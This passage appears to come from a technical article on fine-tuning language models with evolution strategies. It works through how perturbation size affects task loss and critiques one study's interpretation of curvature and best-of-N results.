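Liang and colleagues used random noise to improve models through a method called evolution strategies. The method adds a different random perturbation to each of N copies of the weights, scores each copy on a task, and moves the original weights by the score-weighted average of the perturbations, without computing gradients. About 30 copies per step are enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights, which seems surprising because 30 random directions span only a tiny fraction of the dimensions of the weight space.

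On the mathematics questions, 65 per cent of random perturbations improved the 7-billion-weight model at σ = 0.0001. The share fell to 43 per cent at 0.0003, 11 per cent at 0.001 and zero at 0.003.

The second-order expansion can explain why some draws help even though the average draw raises the loss. The gradient term averages to zero, but on a single draw it can outweigh the curvature term. Pretraining leaves only a small gradient on general text, but the gradient on a particular task can still be large. Suppose that the task's loss has a gradient of length 5 and a trace of 1000, spread over many directions:

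| σ | Average rise (nats) | Scatter between draws | Draws that lower the loss | Average change for the best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 46% | −0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 16% | −0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1% | +0.14 |

If general text has the same trace but a gradient of length 0.1, almost every draw at σ = 0.001 raises the loss on it, so the same perturbation can improve performance on the task and damage the model elsewhere. The best draw gives the largest improvement at an intermediate σ, here about 0.01, because the gradient's effect grows with σ while the damage from curvature grows with σ².

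The number of weights affects this calculation only through the gradient and the trace. This weakens Liang and colleagues' interpretation of their main result. They found that the average improvement from the best of N perturbations levelled off at around N = 30 to 40 for every model size, and they attribute this to a small set of highly curved directions that doesn't grow with the model. But the improvement would level off at about the same N without any special curvature, because the best of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, which is already 91 per cent of the 2.25 expected from the best of 50.

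The probe also used the same 320 questions to choose the best perturbation and to measure its improvement, so a perturbation that only reshuffled lucky and unlucky answers could have scored best. The method does produce real gains over many steps, though, since scores on held-out problems in an arithmetic game also rose before they declined.

Liang and colleagues estimated the curvature of the average task score under noise, rather than the Hessian of the loss, and found that it became concentrated in fewer directions as models grew. Their eigenvalue estimates cast doubt on this result. The most negative were around −10¹², but the average of a score between 0 and 1 under noise of standard deviation σ can't have a curvature larger in magnitude than about 0.48/σ² in any direction. That limit is 48 million at σ = 0.0001, the smallest noise in their other tests, so sampling error probably dominates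 the estimates. The direct measurements of loss curvature by Meterez and colleagues, described earlier, suggest instead that much of the Hessian's trace is spread over a long tail of directions.
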